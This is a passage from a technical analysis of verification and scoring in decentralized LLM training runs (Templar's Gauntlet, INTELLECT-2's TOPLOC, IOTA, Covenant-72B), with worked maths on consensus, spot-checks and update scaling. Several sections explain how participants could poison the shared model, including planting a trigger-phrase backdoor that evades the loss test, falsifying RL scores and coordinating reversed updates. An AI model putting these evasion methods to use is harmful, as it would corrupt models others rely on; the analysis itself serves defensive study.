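A peer's consensus score is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake match or exceed. The procedure lowers any higher score to the consensus, then averages the scores, weighted by stake. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a peer 0.10, 0.12 and 0.60. Validators with 60% of the stake gave at least 0.12, so the consensus is 0.12 and the 0.60 becomes 0.12. The average is 0.112. Without the adjustment, it would have been 0.232, and the smallest validator could have doubled the pay of a peer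 it favored.

Galaxy Research reports that peers receive 41% of the tokens a subnet distributes, validators and their backers 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%. Bittensor's *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms* explains that validators earn more when their scores are close to the consensus. This discourages favoritism, but it rewards agreement rather than accuracy. If most validators run the same flawed test, a validator that finds the flaw and scores correctly will lose income.

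It also gives validators a reason to copy each other's scores. Bittensor's documentation describes validators that waited for the others to publish their scores, calculated the weighted average and posted it as their own. They avoided the work of testing updates and could earn more than any honest validator. The recommended remedy is to keep scores secret for a while, so that copiers have only outdated ones. Lidin and colleagues do not say whether Templar used this option.

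A party with more than half of the stake can keep any peer's consensus score from rising above the score that party gave it. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) examined this risk across all active subnets, using nearly two years of staking and reward data. It proposes capping each holder's stake at the 88th percentile to make such a takeover harder.

### Who still had to be trusted

The consensus decided how much each peer earned, but not what went into the model. For simplicity, Lidin and colleagues let the validator with the most stake publish the list of the 15 selected peers and the checkpoints that newcomers download. If dishonest, that validator could have chosen 15 accomplices or given newcomers an altered model. Other validators could have noticed, because the updates were public, but the published rules included no vote to overrule it.

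Peers could ignore the list and combine other updates, but their copies of the model would then have drifted from the validator's and their scores would have fallen. The payment system therefore gave them an incentive to follow the list.

The Templar team also wrote the tests, set the thresholds and could change both. In Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One*, a post about its later 72-billion-parameter run, the team says it shortens the time limit for each round when it finds that peers have become faster. All updates passed through cloud storage, so an outage at the provider could have stopped the run. Learn Bittensor describes model storage and part of the governance as centralized.

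In April 2026, the team's founder, Sam Dare, announced that he was leaving Bittensor, which showed the network's dependence on its operator. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) puts the resulting loss in market value at $900 million within twelve hours. Peers earn tokens for their work, so a fall in the token's price also weakens their financial incentive to work honestly.

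### Attacks and changes to the rules

The Templar team has spoken openly about misbehavior, unlike the operators of sahajBERT, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche. TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF* covers a talk by Dare and Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder who built Templar's first version. Participants in the early runs behaved unpredictably, and some attacked the system or looked for ways around its rules. The team concluded that it should make useful work the best way to earn money rather than "fight" participants, and it developed Gauntlet for this purpose.

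The most serious incident that Learn Bittensor reports happened on a Christmas Day, evidently in 2024. Someone found that updates with very large values could disrupt the whole subnet, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. The profile says that stronger defenses followed, but not how much damage the attack did to the model, or whether it hit the 20,000-round run or an earlier attempt. Normalization is probably one of those defenses, since Lidin and colleagues use the same kind of attack to explain why they need it.

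Learn Bittensor also describes peers that copied updates from other buckets. The assigned texts should expose this copying. Other peers worked hard until they had a good rating, then switched off their machines and kept collecting rewards. The quick checks counter this by cutting a peer's μ by a quarter each time it sends nothing.

A more careful free rider could keep sending well-formed but useless updates. If the validator picks 5 of 250 peers at random each round, it tests each one about once every 50 rounds, or 70 minutes, and a given peer has a 13% chance of going untested for 100 rounds. Even after a bad result, μ and the rating change only gradually, so the free rider could stay in the top 15 for some time.

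Kassab and Bloomberg, writing for the Bittensor validator Crucible Labs, argue that this hostile environment produces sturdier systems than the closed runs of Prime Intellect and Nous Research. They are partly right, since Templar had to solve problems that an allow list would have prevented, and it still trained a normal model. But paid participants mostly look for ways to earn more, so their attacks provide little evidence of how Gauntlet would handle someone who wanted to alter the model unnoticed.

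### What the score can miss

An attacker could plant a backdoor by training on its assigned text plus some examples of its own, such as a rare phrase followed by the answer it wants the model to give. Training on the assigned text lowers the loss, and if the added examples reduce that improvement only from 0.0100 to 0.0098, the attacker's ranking will hardly change. The phrase will almost never occur in the validator's random sample. The update would also pass the test for copied work because the attacker did use the assigned text, so Gauntlet would pay for the attack.

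Normalization blocks the method that Sun and colleagues studied, in which the attacker multiplies its update to cancel the averaging. The attacker would instead have to push the model a little each round, with a fifteenth of the total weight. The other 14 peers would not necessarily undo this, since their text doesn't contain the phrase either. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behavior may escape the scoring, and they report no test with a backdoor.

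The validator could also miss some harmful updates because it drew its samples from the training data, which consisted of educational web pages. An update that made the model worse at writing code, for example, might have little effect on the loss.

Gauntlet can also miss general harm if it is small enough. Suppose a peer's updates are worse than its competitors' by 0.001, and chance differences between peers in the same round have a standard deviation of 0.003. Detecting the harm at two standard errors takes (2 × 0.003/0.001)², or 36 tests. At one test per 50 rounds, that takes 1,800 rounds, or 42 hours. A peer with more computing power can do even more harm undetected, because it only has to stay ahead of the peer in 16th place. If it processes twice as much text as the others, it can give up some of that advantage to do harm and still look like a good contributor.

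Harm that is too small to detect may also be too small to matter. *SENTINEL* (2026) studied training in which each peer holds only some of the model's layers, and found that the attacks its detector missed barely changed the loss. The detector works differently from Gauntlet, but the result is reassuring about a slow decline in quality, though less so about backdoors.

### What scoring and selection cost

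For each peer it tests, a validator measures the loss four times, on both assigned and random text before and after applying the peer's update. Testing five peers in a round takes 20 measurements. Each measurement takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, because it doesn't involve calculating gradients.

Lidin and colleagues do not give the size of the text samples or the total amount of computation. With 40,000 tokens per sample, a validator would do about two-thirds as much computation in a round as a peer running the standard script. With 400,000 tokens, it would do nearly seven times as much as the peer. Every additional validator repeats this work. Testing all 250 peers in every round would take 50 times as much computation.

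Testing only five peers saves computation but leaves most updates unchecked. If the validator picks them at random from 250, it would test none of the 15 peers contributing to the model in about 73% of rounds, and the model would then change entirely on the basis of ratings from earlier rounds. This share would be smaller with fewer active peers, or with several validators testing different ones.

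The competition probably used far more computing power than the scoring. With 250 peers registered and 15 places, up to 94% of the updates in a round never reached the model. The team regards the unselected peers as a reserve that can step in when a leading peer becomes unreliable. But the AdamW baseline achieved the same benchmark results with the output of 15 workers, each doing work that one H100 could finish within a round, while the open run occupied nearly 200 GPUs.

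## INTELLECT-2 and IOTA in 2025: checking work by repeating part of it

Unlike Gauntlet, two other systems from 2025 check a contributor's calculation itself. A validator repeats a sample of the work and compares the results. Prime Intellect used this method in INTELLECT-2, and Macrocosmos, a company that runs a subnet on Bittensor, built it into the design of IOTA. Both had to decide how far apart two honest results may be, a question Psyche's designers had left open.

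Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to make INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, rather than pretraining a new model. The run still shows which part of the work the company, which also made INTELLECT-1, was willing to give to strangers.

### Strangers generate text, trusted machines train

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. In each round of INTELLECT-2, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 math and coding problems, or 4,096 answers. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, minus a small penalty for missing a requested length. Training then compared each answer's score with the average for the same problem. Ignoring the length penalty, if 4 of the 16 answers were correct, the average was 0.25, so a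 correct answer scored 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below.

In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines generated the answers, while Prime Intellect checked them with its own validators and trained the model on its own cluster. According to Prime Intellect, generating took about 4.5 times as much computation as training, so outsiders could supply around four-fifths of the computing power without sending an update. This removed the main weakness of INTELLECT-1, where one oversized update could cancel everyone else's work. Prime Intellect's cluster computed every gradient and clipped it to a norm of 0.1, so a hostile contributor could only try to corrupt the training with bad text or false scores.

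The hardware requirements were also much lower. Prime Intellect wrote in its launch announcement that a machine with four RTX 3090s, which are older gaming cards, was enough. The contributor installed a program that checked the hardware, registered the machine on a public ledger and waited for an invitation. A central program, the orchestrator, regularly looked for new machines and invited them, apparently without human approval.

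Few people seem to have used this opening. The acknowledgments list 18 contributors. They include mev_pete and primeprimeint1234, who had also contributed to INTELLECT-1, and jackminong, who is presumably the co-author Jack Min Ong.

After each round, the generators downloaded the new weights, a 62-gigabyte file, from relay servers that Prime Intellect controlled. Each generator computed a hash of its copy and compared it with one published by the trainers, a check that newcomers to INTELLECT-1 did not have. Prime Intellect considered letting generators pass the weights to one another but rejected the idea, partly because they would have seen each other's IP addresses and could have attacked each other.

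### How TOPLOC recognizes the right model

A generator can save money by running a smaller model, or the right model at lower numerical precision, and the text may still look normal. TOPLOC, a method from Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, detects this from the numbers inside the model:

1. Every 32 tokens, the generator records the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model works out the next token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this list has 4,096 entries.
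2. It keeps the 128 largest entries and their positions, compresses them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes, and sends the fingerprint with the text.
3. A validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares its hidden states with the fingerprints.

The validator can do this up to 100 times faster than the generator wrote the text. A generator produces one token at a time, and the GPU reads the model's weights from memory for each one. The validator already has all the tokens and can process them in a single pass.

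The compression uses a polynomial. Suppose the two largest entries are 3, at position 2, and 9, at position 5. The line P(x) = 2x − 1 passes through both points, so the generator can send the coefficients 2 and −1 instead of two positions and two values. A validator that finds its own largest entries at positions 2 and 5 calculates P(2) = 3 and P(5) = 9 and compares the results with its own values. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points, using whole-number remainders to avoid rounding.

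Ong and colleagues chose the largest entries because rounding affects them least. Computers store numbers in a form of scientific notation. In 3.2 × 10⁵, 5 is the exponent and 3.2 is the mantissa. Across 2,000 responses, 99.5% of the 128 largest entries had the same exponent when recomputed, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 entries.

A fingerprint fails if more than 38 of its 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match. The tests left a wide gap on both sides of that limit:

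| What the generator did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on various GPUs | At most 20 |
| Ran the right model with various attention software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

The validator needs the mantissas to detect low precision. When a generator used 16-bit numbers and the validator 32-bit ones, sometimes no exponent differed, but the average mantissa difference was at least 27,892, above the limit of 256.

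Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed cheats, which is encouraging, but their tests were fairly small. To compare GPUs, they had three models answer 400 prompts each, with 512 tokens per answer. Zero errors in 1,200 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.25%. INTELLECT-2 needed 4,096 answers per round, so even at an error rate of 0.1%, validators would have flagged about four honest answers per round if they had checked them all. Its answers were also much longer, up to 32,000 tokens, and rounding differences grow moderately with length.

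The paper describes several cheats that are harder to detect. The check separates 8-bit from 16-bit precision by only a small margin, and a slightly retrained copy of the model may pass. The most serious gap is that the fingerprint does not show what produced the text. A contributor could write the text by hand, or generate it with a model that takes less compute, then run it through the right model to get a valid fingerprint.

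### The other checks, and a gap in the scoring

Prime Intellect added a test to INTELLECT-2 for text that the model had not generated itself. When a model generates text, it mostly picks tokens to which it gives a high probability. Text from another source also contains many tokens to which the model gives a probability near zero, so the validators checked for a second cluster of probabilities near zero. A contributor could also save work by cutting an answer short, so the validators required each answer to reach the maximum length or end with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.

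Contributors could not choose easy problems either. The software picked each machine's problems with a random seed equal to its address times the round number, plus the number of answer files it had already submitted in that round. The validators repeated the draw to confirm that the machine had used those problems. They also rejected files in the wrong format and scores outside a plausible range.

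This range test is the only check on scores that Prime Intellect describes, even though the generators ran the model's code and calculated the scores themselves. In the example with 4 correct answers out of 16, a hostile contributor could report 0 for those four and 1 for the other twelve. The average would become 0.75, and training would favor the wrong answers. The model would still have produced every answer, so the fingerprints would be valid. Scoring the answers again would prevent this, and is simple for a math problem with a known solution. The trainers may have done so, but the technical report doesn't mention it.

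If a file failed a check, the validators rejected it, and the software imposed a financial penalty on the contributor, called "slashing", and removed the machine from the run. Prime Intellect does not give the size of the penalty. Its relay servers could also block an offender's IP address, though an attacker could rent another machine.

### What the checks cost, and what happened in the run

Creating fingerprints reduced the generators' speed by about 1%. The validators checked only a random part of the submitted data, usually within a minute. In the main experiment, sending out the weights took 14 minutes on average, and collecting enough checked answers took another 29. The trainers needed about 21 minutes per round. They were seldom idle because they worked on answers from earlier versions of the model while new answers arrived. In a test on a much smaller model, answers from a version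 four steps old did not harm learning.

For the live run, Prime Intellect does not give an error rate or say how many files it rejected or machines it removed, and it does not report any attacks. TOPLOC was running, but the published evidence that it catches cheating comes from the company's laboratory tests.

The faults it does report arose in training. In one case, the model collapsed late in training when the engineers used torch.compile, a tool that speeds up calculations. They suspected a single faulty routine and turned the tool off everywhere. Checks on contributors would not have found a fault in the operator's own software.

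The finished model scored 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5, probably because the training covered only math and code. As with INTELLECT-1, these results do not suggest large-scale sabotage, but a small amount of damage could go undetected.

### From open participation back to one cluster

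A month later, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced a second project with "no permission required" to join, which generated training data with DeepSeek-R1-0528. This model is too big for one consumer GPU, so machines worked in groups, each holding part of the model and passing its results to the next. The whole group earned its reward if the final output was correct. Otherwise, validators replayed the stages in order, found the first faulty machine and cut its reward.

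The announcement also acknowledges that the original TOPLOC could not detect text from another source. A new version addresses this by using the random numbers with which a model chooses among likely tokens. If these numbers are reproducible, a validator can work out which token the model should have chosen. Prime Intellect says that more than 1,250 GPUs joined within three days and that the new version ensured honest computation.

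The company planned to use the resulting tasks for another distributed reinforcement learning run and to build a coding model called INTELLECT-3. But *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter model that the company trained on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs over two months. In the reinforcement learning stage, 16 servers trained the model and 44 generated answers, all on a fast data-center network. The report describes no outside contributors and does not explain the change of plan.

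Transfer speed may have been one reason. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 212 gigabytes. Sending them at the average speed of INTELLECT-2's broadcasts would take about 48 minutes, but a training step took only 25 minutes.

Even on these trusted machines, the training and generating software could give noticeably different probabilities for the same token with the same weights. Senghaas and colleagues found that this could make a run crash after several days. Their software ignores any token if the ratio of its two probabilities is below 0.5 or above 5. They added this rule for numerical reasons, but in an open run it would probably also filter out some text from the wrong model.

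SYNTHETIC-2 appears to be the last project that Prime Intellect opened to strangers. In a text that Intel Capital published and that was online in July 2026, Prime Intellect presents itself as a supplier of training software and computing power to businesses.

### IOTA and the replay of a peer's work

IOTA applies rechecking to pretraining. On Macrocosmos' older network, each participant trained a whole model alone, and the one with the best model received the reward. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes training one shared model in which each participant holds only some of the layers, so that people with smaller GPUs can take part. Anyone may register at any time. A central orchestrator assigns each new participant a layer, and the participant starts work after the next full synchronization.

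Peers with the first layer read the text and pass their results, called activations, to a peer with the next layer. The last peer computes the loss, and gradients travel back along the same path. A dishonest peer is therefore more disruptive than in a run where every peer holds the full model. If it sends false activations, every later peer on that path works with bad input, and every earlier one receives misleading gradients.

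A validator picks a random peer to check and copies that peer's weights and optimizer state during a full synchronization. It then processes the same inputs and compares its results with the peer's. Because both start from the same state, the validator doesn't have to reconstruct the peer's momentum first, as it would in Psyche's design. The peer does not know when a validator is following it.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers a and b is

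cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the two results point in the same direction, and small rounding differences barely change it. But the cosine ignores length. If the correct result is (3, 4) and a peer sends (3,000, 4,000), the cosine is still 1. A validator would need to compare the lengths as well, and Quinque and colleagues mention neither a length check nor the similarity that a peer must reach.

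Peers earn a fixed credit for each backward pass, the step in which they compute gradients, so unlike in Gauntlet, they have no reason to look for a better training method. Each credit lasts for a set period and then drops to zero. Numerical simulations suggested that if credits last less than ten hours, the network would need to synchronize several times an hour to keep pay reasonably stable.

### Two peers for every average

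Peers with the same layer also have to average their weights, and a peer could falsify the average even if its training was honest. IOTA therefore gives each averaging task to two peers. With N peers in a layer, the software divides the weights into N(N − 1)/2 pieces, one for every pair. Both members of a pair download their piece from every peer in the layer, average the copies and upload the result, and the two results should match.

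With three peers, A, B and C, there are three pieces. If C falsifies its averages, the results disagree within the pairs AC and BC but agree within AB, which identifies C. In a demonstration with 50 peers, the 10 deceptive ones stood out because they disagreed with all the others.

The scheme also tolerates crashes, since a piece is lost only if both of its peers fail. If k of N peers fail, the lost share is k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)). With 5 failures among 50 peers, this is 0.8%, and with 17 it is 11%. (The paper prints this formula as the share that survives, but its conclusions use the correct value.)

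Two dishonest peers can falsify the piece they share by uploading the same wrong result. Accomplices could find their shared pieces by showing each other their assignments, although Quinque and colleagues argue that collusion is difficult because peers know only their own. Ten accomplices among 50 peers would control 45 of the 1,225 pieces, or 3.7% of that layer's weights.

Double averaging also does not detect damaged weights uploaded by a peer, because both members of every pair will average them correctly and agree on a damaged result. The paper mentions robust averaging as a possible extension. Without it, a validator has to catch the peer by replaying its training.

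The second calculation increases traffic by about a third. With N peers and weights of size W, each peer transfers 4W + 2W/N, compared with 3W + W/N if only one peer averages each piece. For 50 peers and one gigabyte of weights, that is 4.04 gigabytes instead of 3.02.

### Estimating contributions from paths

Quinque and colleagues propose another check, CLASP, which needs no replay. The orchestrator sends each sample of text along a random path with one peer per layer, and records the path and the final loss. A peer whose paths have an unusually high average loss is suspect.

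The simulation has five layers with five peers each. The normal loss is 4.5, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a malicious peer raises the loss by 10%. If there is only one malicious peer, the paths through it average 4.95. Peers in other layers share a fifth of their paths with it, so they average 4.59. Honest peers in the malicious peer's layer never share a path with it and average 4.50. After about 100 samples per peer, these averages are accurate to within roughly 0.03, so the malicious peer is easy to identify.

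If the malicious peer raised the loss by only 0.1%, or 0.0045, it would be much harder to find. The orchestrator would need about 7,900 samples per peer to detect the increase at two standard errors. Like Gauntlet, CLASP can miss backdoors. It also assumes that the recorded losses are correct and that peers in different layers do not collude.

This was only a toy model with made-up losses, and it didn't involve training a language model. Macrocosmos left CLASP out of the first release, which it planned to launch on Bittensor's main network on 2 June 2025. The paper's largest training experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 400 million tokens, and tested how far peers could compress activations, not how the network handled attacks. The paper doesn't report the number of live peers, throughput or faults. The launch design included replay and double averaging, but the paper doesn't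 show either stopping an attack in a live run.

### How many false results escape random checks

Both systems save computation by checking only a sample. Suppose validators check each unit of work independently with probability q. One false unit escapes with probability 1 − q, and k false units all escape with probability

(1 − q)ᵏ

The added computation depends on how much each check requires. In IOTA, a validator repeats a peer's forward and backward passes, so a check takes about as much computation as the original work. A TOPLOC check can take as little as a hundredth of that.

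| Share checked | Chance that 10 false units all escape | Chance that 100 all escape | Added computation, full replay | Added computation, TOPLOC at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1% |

Checking a small sample usually misses a single false result. DRACO's majority vote would reject it, but would require far more computation. With TOPLOC, an operator could feasibly check every result if it also accepted the 1% overhead for generators to make fingerprints.

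The formula assumes that every check on a false unit exposes it. If a check exposes a false unit only with probability d, the chance that all k false units escape is (1 − qd)ᵏ. With q = 10%, the chance that 44 false units all escape is 1% if the test is perfect, but 10% if it catches only half of the false units it checks. If d is zero, as for a false score that no one recalculates, more sampling does not help.

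It also assumes independent checks, but IOTA's checks are not independent because each validator follows one peer for the whole period between synchronizations. With one validator and 50 peers, a given peer has a 2% chance of being picked, so a peer that cheats for a full period has a 98% chance of escaping detection, however many false activations it sends. With a synchronization every 20 minutes, a peer that cheated all day would still have a 23% chance of escaping. Fifty validators could follow every peer at once, but they would double the computation.

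Spot checks also require an honest validator and a penalty large enough to deter cheating. If a unit of work costs one cent and validators check 1% of units, a cheater saves one cent per unit and expects to lose 1% of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed one dollar, or 100 times the saving, to make cheating unprofitable. Removal from the run is a weaker deterrent if the cheater can register again for less than that. Someone who wants to damage the model may cheat even at a loss, and in IOTA the other peers will already have trained on the false activations by the time a validator finds them.

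## Covenant-72B: open participation at 72 billion parameters

The Templar team kept Gauntlet for its next large model and did not adopt IOTA's method of repeating contributors' work. The team, by then a company called Covenant AI, described the run in March 2026 with two researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. *Covenant-72B* reports a model with 72.7 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as the one Lidin and colleagues trained with Gauntlet a year earlier. Peers, who needed no one's approval to take part, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

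### What it took to join

Registration on Bittensor was open, but Covenant AI expected each peer to have at least eight B200s, which are newer Nvidia data-center GPUs than the H100s used in INTELLECT-1. One reason is memory. At 32-bit precision, the weights of a 72.7-billion-parameter model and the two extra numbers its optimizer stores per parameter take up about 870 gigabytes, while eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. Speed also mattered because each round allowed a fixed 20 minutes for training, so a slower machine would have processed less text and ranked lower.

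The requirement excludes a volunteer with a gaming card as reliably as an allow list would. At 21 minutes per round, the run's 6,190 rounds would take 91 days without interruptions. Renting eight GPUs for that long would cost about $26,000 at $1.49 per GPU per hour. Prime Intellect once quoted that price for the H200, an older model, and B200s probably cost more.

Unlike an allow list, a hardware requirement screens participants by what they can afford rather than by their identity. At the same price, a saboteur who needs a single day in the run would pay less than $300. The requirement is more useful against a Sybil attack, since each fake peer has to produce updates good enough for selection. Nine such peers would need 72 GPUs if Gauntlet's test for copied work forced the attacker to train each one separately.

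### From one peer's bucket to all the others

One round worked as follows:

1. Each peer started from the shared model and trained for 30 steps on text that it had downloaded in advance. With the standard batch size, this came to 11.8 million tokens.
2. The peer compressed its pseudo-gradient and uploaded it to its own storage bucket at the cloud provider Cloudflare. Everyone on the network could see where the bucket was.
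3. The validator fetched the updates, ran quick checks on all of them and measured how some of them changed the loss.
4. It selected up to 20 of the highest-scoring peers and announced the list.
5. Every peer downloaded the selected updates, scaled them, averaged them and applied the result to its copy of the model.

Since peers never connect to each other directly, a crash cannot break a ring as it could in INTELLECT-1.

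The team prepared the training text centrally so that the validator would know which part each peer should have used. These parts could overlap. Gauntlet's test for copied work relies on peers having different texts, so a free rider whose assigned text largely matched another peer's could probably copy that peer's update and still pass. The paper doesn't report how much overlap there was.

### Sending one value in 64

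Peers in the 1.2-billion-parameter run had exchanged updates after every training step. For the larger model, the team used SparseLoCo, which *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) presents as related to DiLoCo. Peers train alone for a while, as in INTELLECT-1, but then send only a small part of the resulting update.

SparseLoCo divides each tensor into chunks of 4,096 values, and the peer sends the 64 largest in each chunk. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to identify its position among the 4,096. This reduces a pseudo-gradient from 291 gigabytes at 32 bits per value to about 2 gigabytes, a factor of 146.

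The peer keeps what it did not send in a buffer e and adds it to its next pseudo-gradient Δ:

sent = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ))

e ← βe + Δ − sent

Top-k picks the largest values, Q rounds them to 2 bits, and β, which was 0.95 in this run, shrinks what remains in the buffer from earlier rounds. For example, if a value is 3 in every round and only values above 5 are sent, it stays in the buffer in the first round. In the second, it grows to 0.95 × 3 + 3 = 5.85, so the peer sends it. This method, called error feedback, replaces the momentum of DiLoCo's outer optimizer.

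Error feedback would make it harder to check a peer's work by repeating it, because the validator would need the peer's buffer as well as its text. Psyche's design has the same problem with momentum. Gauntlet avoids this problem by testing only how the update changes the loss. But the update also includes leftovers from text the peer read in earlier rounds, and these may blur the difference between assigned and random text that the test for copied work depends on. Covenant AI published no measurements of how well that test worked with SparseLoCo.

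### A limit on length but not on direction

In the earlier run, peers scaled every update to a norm of 1. In Covenant-72B, they scaled updates relative to the median norm, so the limit changed with the size of normal updates during training. The paper gives no formula, but the most natural reading is that peers multiplied each selected update Δₖ by m/‖Δₖ‖, where m is the median norm of the selected updates.

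If 15 of 16 selected peers each send an update of 1 and the last sends −1,000, the median length is 1. Scaling therefore shrinks the hostile update to −1, and the average becomes (15 − 1)/16, or 0.875. As with norm clipping, the attacker keeps its one-sixteenth share of the weight.

The shares of several attackers add up, so four attackers reduce the average to (12 − 4)/16, or 0.5, and eight reduce it to zero. Nine attackers reverse the average and also control the median, so they can make the reversed step as large as they like.

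A smaller coalition could be enough in practice, because honest updates don't all point the same way. If 12 honest updates of length 1 had unrelated directions, their sum would have a length of √12, or about 3.5. Four attackers sending the same update of length 1 would contribute a length of 4. Real honest updates agree more than this, so attackers would normally need more than four. The number depends on how similar the honest updates are, and the paper gives no figure for that.

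An attacker can also concentrate its permitted length on a few values, as in the earlier run. That run's final sign operation capped how far any parameter could move, but SparseLoCo's published equations average the values without such a step. The 2-bit format might prevent very uneven updates, depending on how the software sets each chunk's scale, which the paper does not specify.

Gauntlet's loss test therefore has to deal with harmful directions, and it can miss backdoors here just as it could in the smaller run.

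### More peers than places

The reward system was designed to attract slightly more peers than the run needed, so that another could take over as soon as one dropped out. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and 16.9 of them contributed to the model.

The gap of 7.5 is the closest figure to a count of rejected updates, but it includes both peers that ranked too low for one of the 20 places and peers that failed a check. An average of three places stayed empty, although the run was meant to have spare peers at all times, so Gauntlet probably rejected some updates while places were free. *Covenant-72B* says that Gauntlet filtered out submissions that seemed "low-quality or bad-faith", for example because of suspected copying. It does not say how many were of each kind, how many honest peers Gauntlet rejected by mistake or whether anyone tried to sabotage the model, and it reports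 no test with a deliberately hostile peer.

At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run. The team counted the identification numbers that Bittensor assigns, and it calls 70 a lower bound on the number of participants because these numbers can change owners. The bound holds only if nobody owned several numbers. One company with five servers could have registered five peers, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent owners, and the number of owners matters more for a coalition attack than the number of peers.

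Fewer peers took part than the team had planned for. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was supposed to fall gradually as the peers worked through the text. With fewer peers, each round covered less text, so the learning rate would have become very small too early. Around training step 80,000, the team therefore held it constant for 13,500 steps, or 450 rounds, before letting it fall again. Twenty peers with standard batches would have finished the main phase in about 4,600 rounds. It took 6,100, equivalent to about 15 full batches per round. The paper reports an average of 16.9 contributing peers and doesn't explain the difference.

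Pay may have been one reason for the shortage. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* says the subnet burned half of the peers' rewards during the run, taking those tokens out of circulation. The paper itself gives no reason for the low participation.

Around step 110,000, the loss stopped improving. The team reduced the outer learning rate, which multiplies the averaged update, from 1 to 0.65, and this helped. A plateau can have many ordinary causes, but a smaller step also reduces the effect of noisy or slightly harmful updates. Without records of which updates were accepted and rejected, nobody can tell whether bad contributions played a part.

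### What the run cost in time

Peers trained for 20 minutes per round and spent an average of 70 seconds on everything else, which gives a compute utilization of 94.5%. INTELLECT-1 reached 83% worldwide with a model about a seventh of the size.

These 70 seconds do not fit the connection speeds in the paper, which assumes at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, a peer would need more than two minutes to upload its 2 gigabytes and about ten minutes to download the updates of 19 others, and utilization would be only about 60%. The times would roughly fit if the speeds were in mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times as fast, as would the paper's figures for an 8-billion-parameter model. The unit may therefore be a misprint. If so, the run achieved its high utilization on connections far faster than a home or small office usually has, which further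 limited participation.

Utilization also excludes the work that Gauntlet did not select. On average, 16.9 of the 24.4 updates submitted per round (69%) went into the model. Multiplying this share by the 94.5% utilization rate gives about 65% of the active peers' time contributing to the result. That is much better than in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, where up to 94% of updates could go unused. These figures also exclude the validator's own computation, which the paper does not quantify.

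### How good the model is

Covenant AI compared its model with the two earlier internet runs and with two models of similar size trained in conventional data centers, K2 from the open-source project LLM360 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
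| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |

Covenant-72B is clearly better than the two earlier models trained over the internet and close to the conventional ones. However, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls it a standard model in *ImportAI 449*, one that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024 but that looks a little old-fashioned in 2026.

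The scores make severe damage from bad updates unlikely, but they cannot show how much Gauntlet or the median scaling contributed. Covenant-72B has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, all five models differ in their training text and methods, and Consilience's training stopped early. To isolate the effect of the defenses, the team would have had to retrain the model without them, using the same peers and text, or add known attackers and observe the results. Either experiment would have been very expensive at this size, but a smaller model would have been enough to test the scaling rule.

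The MMLU result also depends on a short final phase in which peers trained on 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics. This phase used only 1.3% of the total tokens but raised the score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before it, Covenant-72B scored below both conventional models. Since a change in the training text moved the score by more than four points, a loss of a point or two from poor updates would be impossible to recognize in the comparison.

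### The dispute over Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after describing the run, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while claiming not to. Dare said Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away the team's power to moderate its own community channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete and sold tokens at moments that put pressure on the company.

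Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments and had not forced anyone out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. Others accused Dare in turn. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* says he sold all his holdings within hours of the announcement, and asks whether he was a whistleblower or had just cashed out.

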